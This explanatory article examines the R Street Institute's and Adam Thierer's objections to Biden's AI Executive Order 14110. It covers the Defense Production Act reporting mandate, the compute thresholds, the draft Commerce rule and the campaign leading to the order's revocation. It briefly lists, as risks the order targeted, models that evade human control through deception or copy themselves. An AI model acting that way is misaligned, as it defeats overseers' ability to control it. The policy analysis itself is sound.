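# The R Street Institute and Biden's AI Executive Order 14110, from issuance to revocation

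## What is the R Street Institute, and what did the Biden order require of AI developers?

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set federal policy on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" artificial intelligence. It assigned tasks to more than a dozen agencies and required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, published an analysis opposing the order on the day Biden signed it. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow, wrote most of R Street's work on the subject.

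### R Street and Adam Thierer

Former employees of the Heartland Institute, a free-market group best known for disputing climate science, founded the R Street Institute on 1 June 2012. According to its *About R Street* page, its mission is to support "free markets and limited, effective government", and it has more than 70 staff and five regional offices. Technology is one of several subjects it covers, along with energy and criminal justice.

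R Street takes no government funding, and it posts its tax filings for every year from 2012 to 2024. The public copies show totals but need not name donors, so the names tend to come from foundations that publish their own grants. One is the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, whose *R Street Institute* (2014) entry records $250,000 for a project on how Congress operates. In 2015 Hewlett gave another $200,000 for work on free-market clean energy, and a separate Hewlett grant supported R Street's Cybersecurity and Emerging Threats program. That program covers AI, but Thierer works in a different one, and these grants don't show who paid for R Street's work on the Biden order.

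Thierer joined R Street in 2022 after about three decades in free-market policy research at the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute, the Progress & Freedom Foundation (as its president) and then the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. His best-known book, *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), argues that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and that anyone who wants to stop them should bear the burden of proof. It holds that courts and regulators can deal with any harm afterwards under existing law. Thierer has held this view ever since, and contrasts it with the precautionary principle, under which an inventor has to show that a product is safe before selling it.

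Thierer applied the same view to AI in two R Street policy studies in the spring of 2023, half a year before the order. *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* argued that the United States should treat AI as it had treated the internet in the 1990s, when the Clinton administration let private firms lead and Congress created no special regulator. *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* proposed addressing AI's harms through a mix of professional ethics codes, voluntary audits, technical standards and the ordinary law on consumer protection, product liability and discrimination. He opposed both a new AI agency and licenses for models.

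He did favor some governance of AI, including the voluntary risk framework written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The R Street Institute's 30 October 2023 analysis, *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*, recommends "flexible, collaborative, iterative, bottom-up" governance based on what a system does rather than on its inputs or design.

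### What the order could do, and what was in it

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. The president can use one to set priorities and deadlines for agencies and direct how they use their existing powers. An order cannot create new powers over private companies, because those must come from the Constitution or a law passed by Congress, and it cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated. Courts can strike an order down, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. Biden's order left independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, out of its definition of "agency" and only "encouraged" them to act.

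Within those limits, the order was very long and broad. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Structural Challenges Loom for Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) put it at about 20,000 words. It opens with eight principles, on safety, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad. The order gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for safe development and for red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find a model's flaws. It told the Energy Department to build tools to check whether models could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Other parts covered visas for skilled immigrants, labels for AI-generated content, and cloud companies that rent computing power to foreign customers. Soon after the order,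 the administration set up the AI Safety Institute at NIST to test leading models.

The order also laid out a path from voluntary guidance to binding rules for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, banks and hospitals. The Department of Homeland Security was to incorporate NIST's voluntary framework into its safety guidelines for operators. Within 240 days of finishing them, officials were to coordinate steps to "mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof, through regulatory or other appropriate action."

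### The law behind the reporting mandate

Most of the order directed federal agencies, but the reporting mandate bound private companies, so Biden needed a statute to support it. He used the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed on 8 September 1950, in the first months of the Korean War. The act lets the president direct, support and survey private industry for the national defense. Some of its original powers, such as control over consumer credit, ended in the early 1950s. Congress has renewed the rest many times and widened the meaning of "national defense" to include energy, homeland security and critical infrastructure.

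The powers that remain differ greatly in force. Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Title I lets the government require a company to fill government orders first and, in its more drastic and largely untested parts, to accept a contract. Title III provides funding, such as the up to $150 million that the Department of Energy announced for American oil refineries in October 2026. Biden based the mandate on section 705 of Title VII, which concerns information, and used neither Title I nor Title III.

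Section 705 lets the president require reports and records from "any person," inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony, as necessary or appropriate to carry out the Act. It expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security conducts these studies through mandatory surveys, usually on specialized subjects. According to Charlie Bullock's (2024) guide to the mandate for the Institute for Law & AI, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, the bureau had surveyed the AI industry once already, in 1994.

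Those earlier surveys mostly covered an industry at a single moment. Biden's order required reports "on an ongoing basis," with no end date. Critics, including the Mercatus Center, argued that this went beyond what the Act authorized, but *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that nobody took the question to court before the order was revoked.

### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups.

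The first was companies developing "dual-use foundation models," or showing an intent to develop them. This was the order's term for what most people call frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. The definition covered models that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), were trained on broad data, and were useful across many contexts. They also had to perform well at seriously dangerous tasks or be easy to modify to do so. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that met these criteria was covered even if it had safeguards against misuse.

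These companies had to tell the federal government about:

- current and planned training, and the physical and cyber protections around it
- who owned and held the model weights (the learned parameters, which anyone who steals them can run), and how the company guarded them
- the model's results in red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives

Until NIST published its guidance on red-team tests, the order required companies to report the results of any red-team tests they had already run on four dangers: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

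The second group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster, including companies and individuals. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power.

### The thresholds, with a worked example

"Dangerous if modified" is hard to measure before a model exists, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. The Secretary of Commerce was to set the technical conditions and keep them up to date. Until then, the mandate applied at these levels:

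- 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) used to train a model
- 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA
- 10^20 operations per second for a cluster in a single data center, with links between its machines faster than 100 gigabits per second

The commonly cited figures are therefore correct, but they use two different units. The model thresholds are in total computing operations, while the cluster threshold is in operations per second.

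A cluster at its threshold, running at full capacity, would reach the model threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs never use all of a cluster's capacity, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% use, or 4 × 10^19 operations per second, the same run would take 28.9 days. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, so the cluster would reach it in about 42 minutes at 40% use.

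A cluster of that size was huge in 2023. Nvidia's H100, the leading training chip of the time, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision then common in training, so reaching the cluster threshold would have taken about 100,000 of them. But a developer could cross the model threshold without owning a reportable cluster, because a cluster a tenth of the size could do the required computation in about 289 days at 40% utilization.

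At first, hardly any developers had finished models that exceeded the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) found no known model above it as late as early 2025. The European Union's AI Act set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes. The American threshold was meant for the next generation of models, and the order covered the large labs because they had to report planned training. The threshold was also a rule about inputs, the kind Thierer had advised against.

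### Notice, without approval

Section 4.2(a) did not let the Commerce Department refuse a training run, hold back a release or set a minimum score for models. It also did not create a license like the one Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested to the Senate in May 2023. A company that reported alarming test results had met its duty under the section, and the government would have needed some other legal power to stop the model.

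It was still compulsory, unlike the voluntary safety commitments that the large labs had made to the White House earlier in 2023, under which each company decided what to share and when.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

The Commerce Department first sent a one-off survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, to companies it had identified as developing frontier models or planning to. The department needed a rule to make the reports regular, and it published a draft in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September.

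Under the draft, a company would email the Bureau of Industry and Security each quarter if it planned, within the next six months, to train a model using more than 10^26 operations or to acquire a cluster above the threshold. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. For seven quarters after its last reportable activity, a company would have to confirm that it had nothing new to report. The answers would be confidential. The draft also raised the network speed in the cluster definition from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines sit in a single data center. The bureau would use a separate survey for biological models.

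The department expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all of them well-resourced, and compliance to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, a small burden for a firm that can afford 100,000 chips. The bureau's questions were more open-ended. They had to address the topics in Biden's order but "may not be limited to" them, so the bureau could ask for more as the technology changed. Bullock called the rule "dry, common-sense" and procedural, but also noted that it would give the bureau extremely broad powers to gather information, with possible civil and criminal penalties for companies that failed to comply.

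Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI opposed mandatory reporting, but both asked for changes. Anthropic wanted to report twice a year instead of four times and to have more time to respond. OpenAI wanted standardized questions and limits on how the government could use the answers. In October 2024, Bullock expected some amended version of the reporting requirement to take effect unless the next administration scrapped it.

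The department had not finished the rule when Trump took office. His revocation of the Biden order removed the department's instruction to write it. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order. The department never issued a final rule, and the quarterly reports never began. As far as the public record shows, the January 2024 survey was the only time the government collected information under the mandate.

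## What did R Street object to, and how well do its objections hold?

Thierer made R Street's case against the order in two main texts. The first is the analysis R Street published the day Biden signed it. The second is his written testimony to a House subcommittee in March 2024, *White House Overreach on AI* (Thierer, 2024), which made many of the same objections but ranked them differently.

In October 2023 he wrote one sentence about the DPA, saying that the order "stretches" it. He wrote more about agencies turning voluntary guidance into rules and about government purchasing, and he called the order's encouragement of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) "of greater concern." By March he put the DPA first and the FTC second, and had dropped the objection about purchasing.

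Thierer's tone also hardened. His October analysis mostly warned about what agencies could do with the order. Around the same time, he told McClatchy News, for *'Ambitious' plan to regulate AI is unveiled by Biden*, that much of the order was uncontroversial in theory and that the danger lay in agencies reading it too broadly. In March, however, he wrote that the order itself treats new AI services as "guilty until proven innocent."

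### The Defense Production Act

In March, Thierer objected that the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head" because Congress wrote the law to encourage production and Biden used it to curtail some kinds of innovation.

He is right about the law's main purpose, but the law has always contained restraints too. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* originally provided for price, wage and credit controls, and its ban on hoarding scarce materials is still in force. Nicastro (2024) told a House hearing that Congress has also used Title VII, the part Biden relied on, to grant other powers over industry. Under one of them, the president can review foreign investments and block a deal on security grounds. A measure can therefore restrain companies and still fall within the Act.

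The mandate also required reports rather than limits on production, and section 705 gives the president broad power to demand reports. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, Congress added the sentence on industry studies in 2003. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2015) set procedures for the surveys, including penalties for companies that don't answer. The critical infrastructure that the Act protects can be "cyber-based" as well as physical.

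Critics had a better argument about reports with no end date, though the Act offers a partial answer to that too. Section 2 makes it federal policy that agencies responsible for defense purchasing "should continuously assess" what American industry can supply, in peacetime as well as in emergencies, but it creates no power to collect information. Critics could also have cited a condition in section 705. Before the government demands information, someone with authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no adequate data exist elsewhere. A single survey meets that condition more easily than quarterly reports with open-ended questions.

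The most detailed case against the mandate came from Ashley Mehra, a Yale law student writing for the Mercatus Center, where Thierer used to work. In *Executive Orders on AI*, Mehra (2025) concedes that section 705 is a plausible source for the mandate, but objects that the section covers only information needed for "the enforcement or the administration" of the Act, so the reports must serve one of the Act's purposes. She argues from history that those purposes are tangible. Eisenhower used the Act to expand mineral mining, Ford to speed up the Trans-Alaska pipeline, and Trump to get ventilators made during the pandemic. She also notes that AI was not in short supply.

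Mehra expects courts to apply two tests. One comes from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court required a clear "nexus," or connection, between an order by President Clinton and the purposes of the procurement law it relied on. The other is the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find powers of great economic or political significance in a statute that doesn't clearly grant them.

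Mehra's evidence that the mandate had little to do with defense is weak. She quotes passages about bias, fraud and labels for AI content, but these come from the order's opening sections. The stated purpose of Section 4.2(a), which created the mandate, is the continuous availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI," including for national defense and critical infrastructure. The tests it singled out, on dangers such as biological weapons, also relate to defense. Mehra suggests that compliance might be costly enough to trigger the major questions doctrine, but she gives no figure, and the Commerce Department's estimate of the hours needed was low. Her own list of lawful uses includes requiring developers to evaluate and train their models to counter cyberattacks, which would intrude further into a company's work than a duty to report.

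The Commerce Department published its legal defense in the Federal Register with the September 2024 draft rule. It said that makers of military aircraft, satellites and security software already use AI and would need frontier models to stay competitive. The government therefore needed to know which companies could build such models, whether the models were reliable enough for uses where an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could tamper with them. With that information it could decide "whether action is necessary to stimulate development." That purpose is close to what the Act has always been for, and it supplies much of the connection Mehra found missing.

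The reports on dangerous capabilities are harder to justify under the Act. The department argued that the defense industry had to prepare for adversaries who might use frontier models to develop weapons. That argument concerns homeland security, which the Act's definition covers, but it has less to do with what American industry can produce.

Commentators outside R Street disagreed about Biden's use of the Act. In Brookings' *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?*, John Villasenor called it a "problematic expansion." He also warned, as Thierer had not, that a government database of model weights, their owners and the largest computing clusters would give foreign hackers a list of targets. Section 705 makes it a crime to disclose confidential answers, but it doesn't prevent hackers from stealing them. *The AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, left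 open whether Biden had the authority to use the Act this way. Rozenshtein later described Biden's use of the Act as "far more modest" than forcing a company to accept a contract under Title I.

No court is known to have ruled on the mandate before Trump revoked the order. The Institute for Law & AI took the public comments on the draft rule as a sign that a challenge was unlikely. But the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) called the rule an abuse of the Act and asked the department to withdraw it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual reports instead of quarterly ones.

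Thierer's first wording, "stretches", fairly describes permanent reporting under a power that the government had mostly used for one-off surveys. His second, "flips on its head", is not a fair description, because the reporting mandate curtailed nothing and the Act has long allowed the government to demand information.

### Voluntary guidance and back-door regulation

Thierer did not object to agencies using NIST's risk framework as voluntary guidance, but he feared they would gradually turn it into "a sort of back-door regulatory regime," helped by Congress's inaction.

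The order's text supports him more than he claimed. He wrote that the order "appears to empower" agencies to do this, but for critical infrastructure it explicitly told officials to take steps to make the guidelines mandatory. Its section on biological risks also called for a framework to "encourage" companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. It then told agencies that fund life-sciences research to require, as a condition of funding, that recipients buy from suppliers that followed the framework. A supplier could still ignore the framework, but it would lose customers with federal grants.

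"Back-door" is a slightly odd name for the two steps, because the order announced both openly. Agencies also needed existing authority from Congress to impose rules on infrastructure operators, and they would normally have had to publish a draft, take comments and defend the result in court. Thierer's point about Congress still holds, because agencies can base new rules on old statutes without a new vote.

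He also made a broader prediction of a "death by a thousand cuts" across many agencies and issues, but much of the order doesn't fit that. Mark MacCarthy, another Brookings contributor, complained that the order relied too heavily on voluntary measures outside national security. For example, the planned watermark standards would bind government agencies but not private companies.

There was little time to test the prediction. If the Department of Homeland Security finished its guidelines on time, in late April 2024, officials had until about 23 December to coordinate the steps toward making them binding. Trump revoked the order four weeks after that deadline.

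### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC enforces federal consumer protection and competition law. Lina Khan, its chair in 2023, had pursued large technology companies aggressively and, in Thierer's view, had "radicalized" the agency. He thought the order would encourage her to micromanage AI markets and make the FTC the country's de facto AI regulator.

Section 5.3 of the order encourages the FTC to consider, "as it deems appropriate," whether to use its existing powers to protect competition, consumers and workers. It mentions the power to write rules, and section 8 encourages independent regulators to consider new rules. So Thierer was right that the White House wanted the FTC to do more, but the order couldn't make the commission act and gave it no new authority. Courtney Radsch, also writing for Brookings, thought the FTC had received "relatively short shrift" given its importance to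 the market.

In March, Thierer combined this objection with one about the order's language on "algorithmic discrimination." He wrote that together they opened the door to a new regulatory regime "without any express authority from Congress." The order's text doesn't support that. On discrimination, it directed the Attorney General to coordinate enforcement of existing civil rights laws, and the housing department to explain how existing housing and credit laws apply to tenant screening and online advertising.

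The objection also fits poorly with Thierer's own proposals. In the same testimony, he recommends that agencies use the tools they already have, including civil rights law and the law on unfair and deceptive practices. The real disagreement is about timing, because Thierer wanted regulators to act against harms as they appeared, while an FTC rule could restrict a practice before anyone had shown that it hurt people. That is a reasonable objection to what Khan might have done with powers she already had, but a much weaker objection to the order.

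### Government purchasing

Thierer wrote in October that the order "hints" at how agencies could use federal contracts to regulate AI indirectly. The government spends so much on digital systems that its contract terms can influence how companies build them.

The order told the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, to set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. The office was also to recommend how to apply those practices to AI that agencies buy, and then find a way to ensure that contracts followed its guidance. The order also told the Labor Department to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination by AI hiring tools. Cameron Kerry of Brookings, who was not objecting, also expected the order's effects to "carry over" to contractors and research grantees.

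The usual reply is that any large customer sets terms, and a company that dislikes them can sell to someone else. This argument is weaker for AI than for products like office furniture, because a developer may prefer changing one general model to maintaining a special version for the government. On the other hand, the order made the government a bigger customer by discouraging agencies from banning generative AI outright and telling officials to make it easier to buy.

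R Street's warning that officials would rig the terms to suit "predetermined political preferences" remained a prediction. The minimum practices did include measures against disparate impacts (unequal results for different groups), which many conservatives would call a political preference. Courts offered some protection against such rigging. *Reich*, which Mehra cites on the DPA, was about a president's use of procurement law, and the judges held that a possible benefit to the government was not enough to justify an order.

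### "Permission slips"

The October analysis takes its title from a warning that the United States could put innovators in a "regulatory cage," with "many layers of bureaucratic permission slips" before any product could launch. The reporting mandate required notice but not approval, so it does not fit this description.

Thierer's October sentence was conditional, and a few passages elsewhere in the order make it less far-fetched. The Department of Homeland Security was to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help with weapons of mass destruction. In health care, the order called for a policy on AI quality covering the needs of "pre-market assessment," or checking a tool before it goes on sale. These were instructions to study and plan. They could have led to permission requirements in some fields, though imposing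 them on the most dangerous models would probably have taken a new law.

The March version can't be defended this way, because in it Thierer turned a warning about where the order might lead into a claim about what it did. Treating a product as "guilty until proven innocent" means keeping it off the market until its maker proves it safe, and the order did not do that to AI services in general.

### China and Europe

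A claim about competition underlay all these objections. Thierer argued that the United States leads in digital technology because it let companies innovate freely in the 1990s, that Europe fell behind because it regulated, and that Biden's order risked moving America toward the European approach just as China was catching up. He noted in his testimony that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are American and that it is hard to name a European one. He added that if a Chinese company had launched a major generative AI model before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it would have been a "Sputnik moment" for America.

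The gap with Europe is real, but these figures don't show how much of it regulation caused. The list of principles for Congress that Thierer attached to his testimony also credits America's success to skilled immigrants, foreign investors and world-class universities.

The comparison also depends on how much the order resembled European law. The order promised to work with allies on a common framework for AI risks, the same aim Thierer disliked in the British safety summit that week. But it set no general legal standard that a model had to meet before release. It also funded research institutes, launched a pilot program to give researchers computing power, and aimed to train 500 new scientists by 2025.

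A milder version of the prediction is more plausible. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expected that so many agencies acting at once would cause "some blunting of innovation" and raise barriers for newcomers, although it thought a small amount of this was needed. Those barriers would have come from the combined effect of agency rules, since the mandate itself targeted a few well-funded companies.

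Nobody can now check the larger claim against results, because the order lasted less than 15 months and the quarterly reports never began. The continued strength of American AI companies and any Chinese gains during that time are therefore weak evidence of what the full program would have done.

### What R Street approved, and what it wanted instead

R Street supported some of the order. Thierer called its steps on skilled immigration "positive and much-needed." These included faster visa processing for AI workers and clearer routes for startup founders and people of extraordinary ability. He praised the steps again in the principles he gave Congress. He also accepted voluntary use of NIST's framework.

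In place of the order, he asked Congress for a national framework with four parts:

- flexible, risk-based standards, which companies, officials and other interested groups would negotiate and keep revising
- oversight by existing agencies, each in its own field, instead of a new AI regulator
- federal preemption, meaning that national law would override conflicting state and local AI rules
- a "green light" for developers to launch new services without first proving them safe

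Thierer called the last of these the most important. Under the attached principles, Congress should not require every AI system to be able to explain its decisions, and it should handle subjects such as data privacy and driverless cars in separate bills, because one giant bill would probably fail. He also wanted agencies to get more resources for fighting AI fraud where they needed them. Ideally, he wanted Section 230, the law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, to cover AI too.

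This plan addresses Thierer's complaint about presidential power, since Congress can pass laws that go beyond what a president can order. It is less convincing as a replacement for the reporting mandate. Existing agencies know about medical devices, cars and banks, but the dangers in section 4.2 come from general-purpose models that belong to no single industry and may do harm before any agency sees a product. Thierer noted that developers already ran red-team tests regularly, but none of his ten principles would have required them to show the government the results.

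The plan also needed a Congress willing to pass it. Thierer himself had written in October that comprehensive AI legislation looked unlikely in the near term, and in February 2024 he was unsure whether that Congress could pass any AI policy in an election year. In a footnote to the testimony, he argued that anyone who wanted a stable policy needed a law, because a different president could change the order "with the stroke of a pen." This was one of his better points, since Trump revoked the order ten months later.

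## Who else campaigned against the order, and did R Street influence its repeal?

On the day Biden signed the order, The Washington Times (2023) quoted criticism of it from Thierer and NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. NetChoice warned of "red tape" and said existing laws already dealt with many concerns about AI. Two days later, in Hardcore Software's *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky called the order a case of "regulatory capture". He argued that the largest firms had shaped it through their lobbyists and wanted to thwart open-source AI.

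### Taxpayer groups and Americans for Prosperity

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2023), a small-government group, responded on 3 November. It cited Thierer's remark that the order "stretches" the DPA and shared his dislike of Khan's FTC. But it focused more on party politics than he did, objecting that the order could insert "left-wing policy biases" into AI and that the order pandered to organized labor.

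The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* said the mandate violated developers' privacy and property rights and warned of a "backdoor licensing regime." Thierer had used a similar phrase about voluntary guidance, which it fits better because the mandate did not require licenses. The group wanted Congress to define the DPA's uses more narrowly and to approve any new interpretation of it. It also doubted that AI models could help anyone build weapons, because a $5 million prize for one that could match a Math Olympiad gold medalist was still unclaimed, though AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

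Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group that the Koch brothers founded, campaigned against the order for nearly a year. Its sister foundation requested government records in November 2023 and sued on 10 January 2024, after the Commerce Department and NIST missed their deadlines to respond. In its complaint, Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) asked a federal court in Washington to make the two agencies hand over the records, but did not challenge the order itself. The foundation wanted any records on the legal authority for the reporting mandate, emails from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and other officials, and documents on the AI Safety Institute's funding and legal basis. Its proposed search terms included "Obama" and the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, so it apparently hoped to learn who had influenced the order.

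The group objected mainly to emergency powers. It called AI "a reality, not an emergency" in Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024). In The Hill's *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn't intelligent*, two of its analysts had already urged Congress to consider letting the DPA lapse in 2025 unless lawmakers reformed it.

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who was drafting AI legislation with the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, made the same argument. *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (Chatterjee and Bordelon, 2024), a Politico article, quotes him as saying "There's not a national emergency" on AI. This argument is weak because section 705 of the Defense Production Act allows the government to study industry in peacetime too. In the same article, Thierer relied on the law's title instead, saying that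 the Act was about production "and not restriction." NetChoice's general counsel predicted a "swift rebuke from the courts," but the courts never issued one.

### Twenty state attorneys general

In early February 2024, 20 Republican state attorneys general, led by Sean Reyes of Utah, wrote to Raimondo in response to her department's request for information. They argued that the DPA lets a president order materials for military defense but not supervise the development of a new technology.

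The attorneys general also feared that the government would use AI rules to suppress what it considered "disinformation." Free speech was a much smaller part of Thierer's case. He wanted Congress to override state AI rules, while the attorneys general asked the administration to work with the states as well as with Congress.

### The hearing of 21 March 2024

Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, chaired the House subcommittee that held the hearing "White House Overreach on AI." At an earlier hearing in December, recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Policy on AI* (2024), she had said that the order mostly addressed specific risky uses of AI instead of regulating the technology itself, and that no one could yet judge its impact. But by March she was calling the order's use of the DPA "quite frankly, illegal," citing the attorneys general in support.

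Three of the four witnesses opposed the order: Thierer, Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. Huddleston objected that the president was acting while Congress was still debating the issue. She also said, incorrectly, that developers would have to "submit to government-run red teaming." The order only required companies to report their test results.

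Chilson made the most detailed legal argument. He said the United States already led the world in AI, so there was no shortage for the DPA to fix, and collecting reports would not increase production. He added that the DPA could not replace legislation while Congress was considering 28 AI bills. He also worried that the order's definition of AI was broad enough to cover ordinary business software.

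The Democrats' witness, Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings, defended the order as "preparation" that followed years of public discussion. She said the White House had turned to the DPA because Congress had not acted. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, agreed. He said the sitting Congress had passed 31 laws, half of them to name post offices, and the president had done "what Congress ought to do."

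Several Republicans asked about the Defense Production Act. Tim Burchett asked what goods the order required companies to produce, and Chilson said documents full of sensitive information. Burchett then asked whether the government had ever used the Act to extract information from companies rather than encourage production. "Not that I am aware of," Thierer replied, and Chilson knew of no earlier case either. The Bureau of Industry and Security had used the Act for years to conduct mandatory surveys of companies, but nobody at the hearing mentioned them.

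William Timmons asked whether a chief executive or board member could go to jail for failing to report. Thierer said the attorneys general had asked the Commerce Department about the process but had not yet received answers. Mace asked whether a president could use the same reasoning to demand secrets from companies in any new field. Thierer said yes, and Chilson said the order offered "no limiting principle." That concern was reasonable, given how broadly Congress had worded section 705.

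### Efforts to block the mandate in Congress

Before the hearing, Republican senators had started looking for a way to stop the mandate. In January, staff for Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, told Chatterjee and Bordelon that his office was exploring changes to the DPA to weaken the order. John Thune, then the Republican whip, was working with him.

Cruz later proposed committee amendments, including one to repeal the order. Some failed, but one to limit federal action against AI bias advanced as part of a bipartisan bill on the AI Safety Institute, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at AI Executive Order*. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, challenged Raimondo about the DPA at a budget hearing in June 2024. She replied by citing other uses of the Act, such as for semiconductors, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's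 *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024).

No ban on using the DPA this way is known to have become law before Trump revoked the order. Rep. Sam Liccardo (2026), a California Democrat, later introduced an amendment to the Act that addressed a different problem. It would have stopped the Pentagon from retaliating against developers that put safeguards on their technology.

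### Support for the mandate from the right and from technologists

Some experts whom Republicans consulted liked the mandate. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, was one of the majority's witnesses at the December hearing. In the House Oversight Committee transcript, he says he was "particularly impressed" by the order's attention to models that could help make biological or cyber weapons. He described its requirements as basic disclosures and minimal safety testing. He worried that agencies, preoccupied with hypothetical harms, would adopt AI too slowly.

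Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the emphasis on testing because "you can't manage what you can't measure," The Washington Times reported. In Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* (2024), Divyansh Kaushik, a technology policy specialist, argued that without the order's information gathering, officials would lack what they needed to design good regulation or legislation. R Street's Thierer wanted Congress to write the rules, and that information could have helped it do so.

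Defense One cited a fall 2023 Ipsos poll in which more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans supported many of the order's initiatives, such as standards and tests for safe AI.

### From an Iowa rally to the party platform

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump promised in the same sentence to cancel the order and to "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens" (The Washington Times, 2024). The order had little to do with censorship. It did not address content moderation on social media, apart from its plans for watermarks and standards for AI-generated content.

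The Republican Party promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal the order, which it called "dangerous," because it said the order "hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In its place, the party promised AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing." Defense One asked the Republican National Committee for more detail but got none, and the Trump campaign did not reply.

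Thierer called the GOP platform an "unsurprising backlash" in the Washington Examiner's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, and told Defense One that Biden's order had politicized AI and derailed bipartisan work on a law. In November 2024, after Trump's victory, he told The Washington Times that he fully expected a repeal, but that the new team's views on open-source AI and state regulation were unclear. In these comments he sounds like an outsider rather than someone helping to write the policy, though an adviser might also be discreet.

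### How much R Street contributed

Reporters quoted Thierer on the day Biden issued the order, before its first major deadlines, after the platform vote and after the election. He was clearly one of the order's best-known critics, but these quotes do not show that anyone in Trump's campaign acted on what he said.

Thierer's allies cited him too. Besides the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, Americans for Prosperity (2024) quoted his warning that the order could "stifle America's technology base," and Chatterjee and Bordelon noted that the American Enterprise Institute and the Consumer Technology Association had cited his AI writings. Thierer (2024), in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, in turn cited Americans for Prosperity's announcement of its lawsuit to support his main claim about the DPA, and Sinofsky's essay for the phrase "guilty until proven innocent." For his statement that "many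 others" thought the order went beyond the law, he cited the Politico article, which quoted him as one of the critics. He and Chilson had also written together against AI licensing in June 2023. Because these critics knew and used each other's work, the number of citations exaggerates how many of them had reached their views independently.

On the DPA, other groups may even have influenced R Street. Americans for Prosperity's analysts developed the argument about production in late 2023, and the attorneys general made it in February. Thierer didn't make the Act his main objection until March, when he cited both groups. He may have reached that view by himself, but the order of events suggests that his allies helped persuade him of the objection's importance.

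The best evidence that Thierer influenced a lawmaker comes from the hearing. Representative Eric Burlison of Missouri read aloud a sentence from Thierer's October analysis, about the danger to American competitiveness, and asked him whether the order had gone too far. Thierer answered, "It very well could." Mace, who chaired the hearing, credited her opening arguments to the attorneys general and to Villasenor of Brookings.

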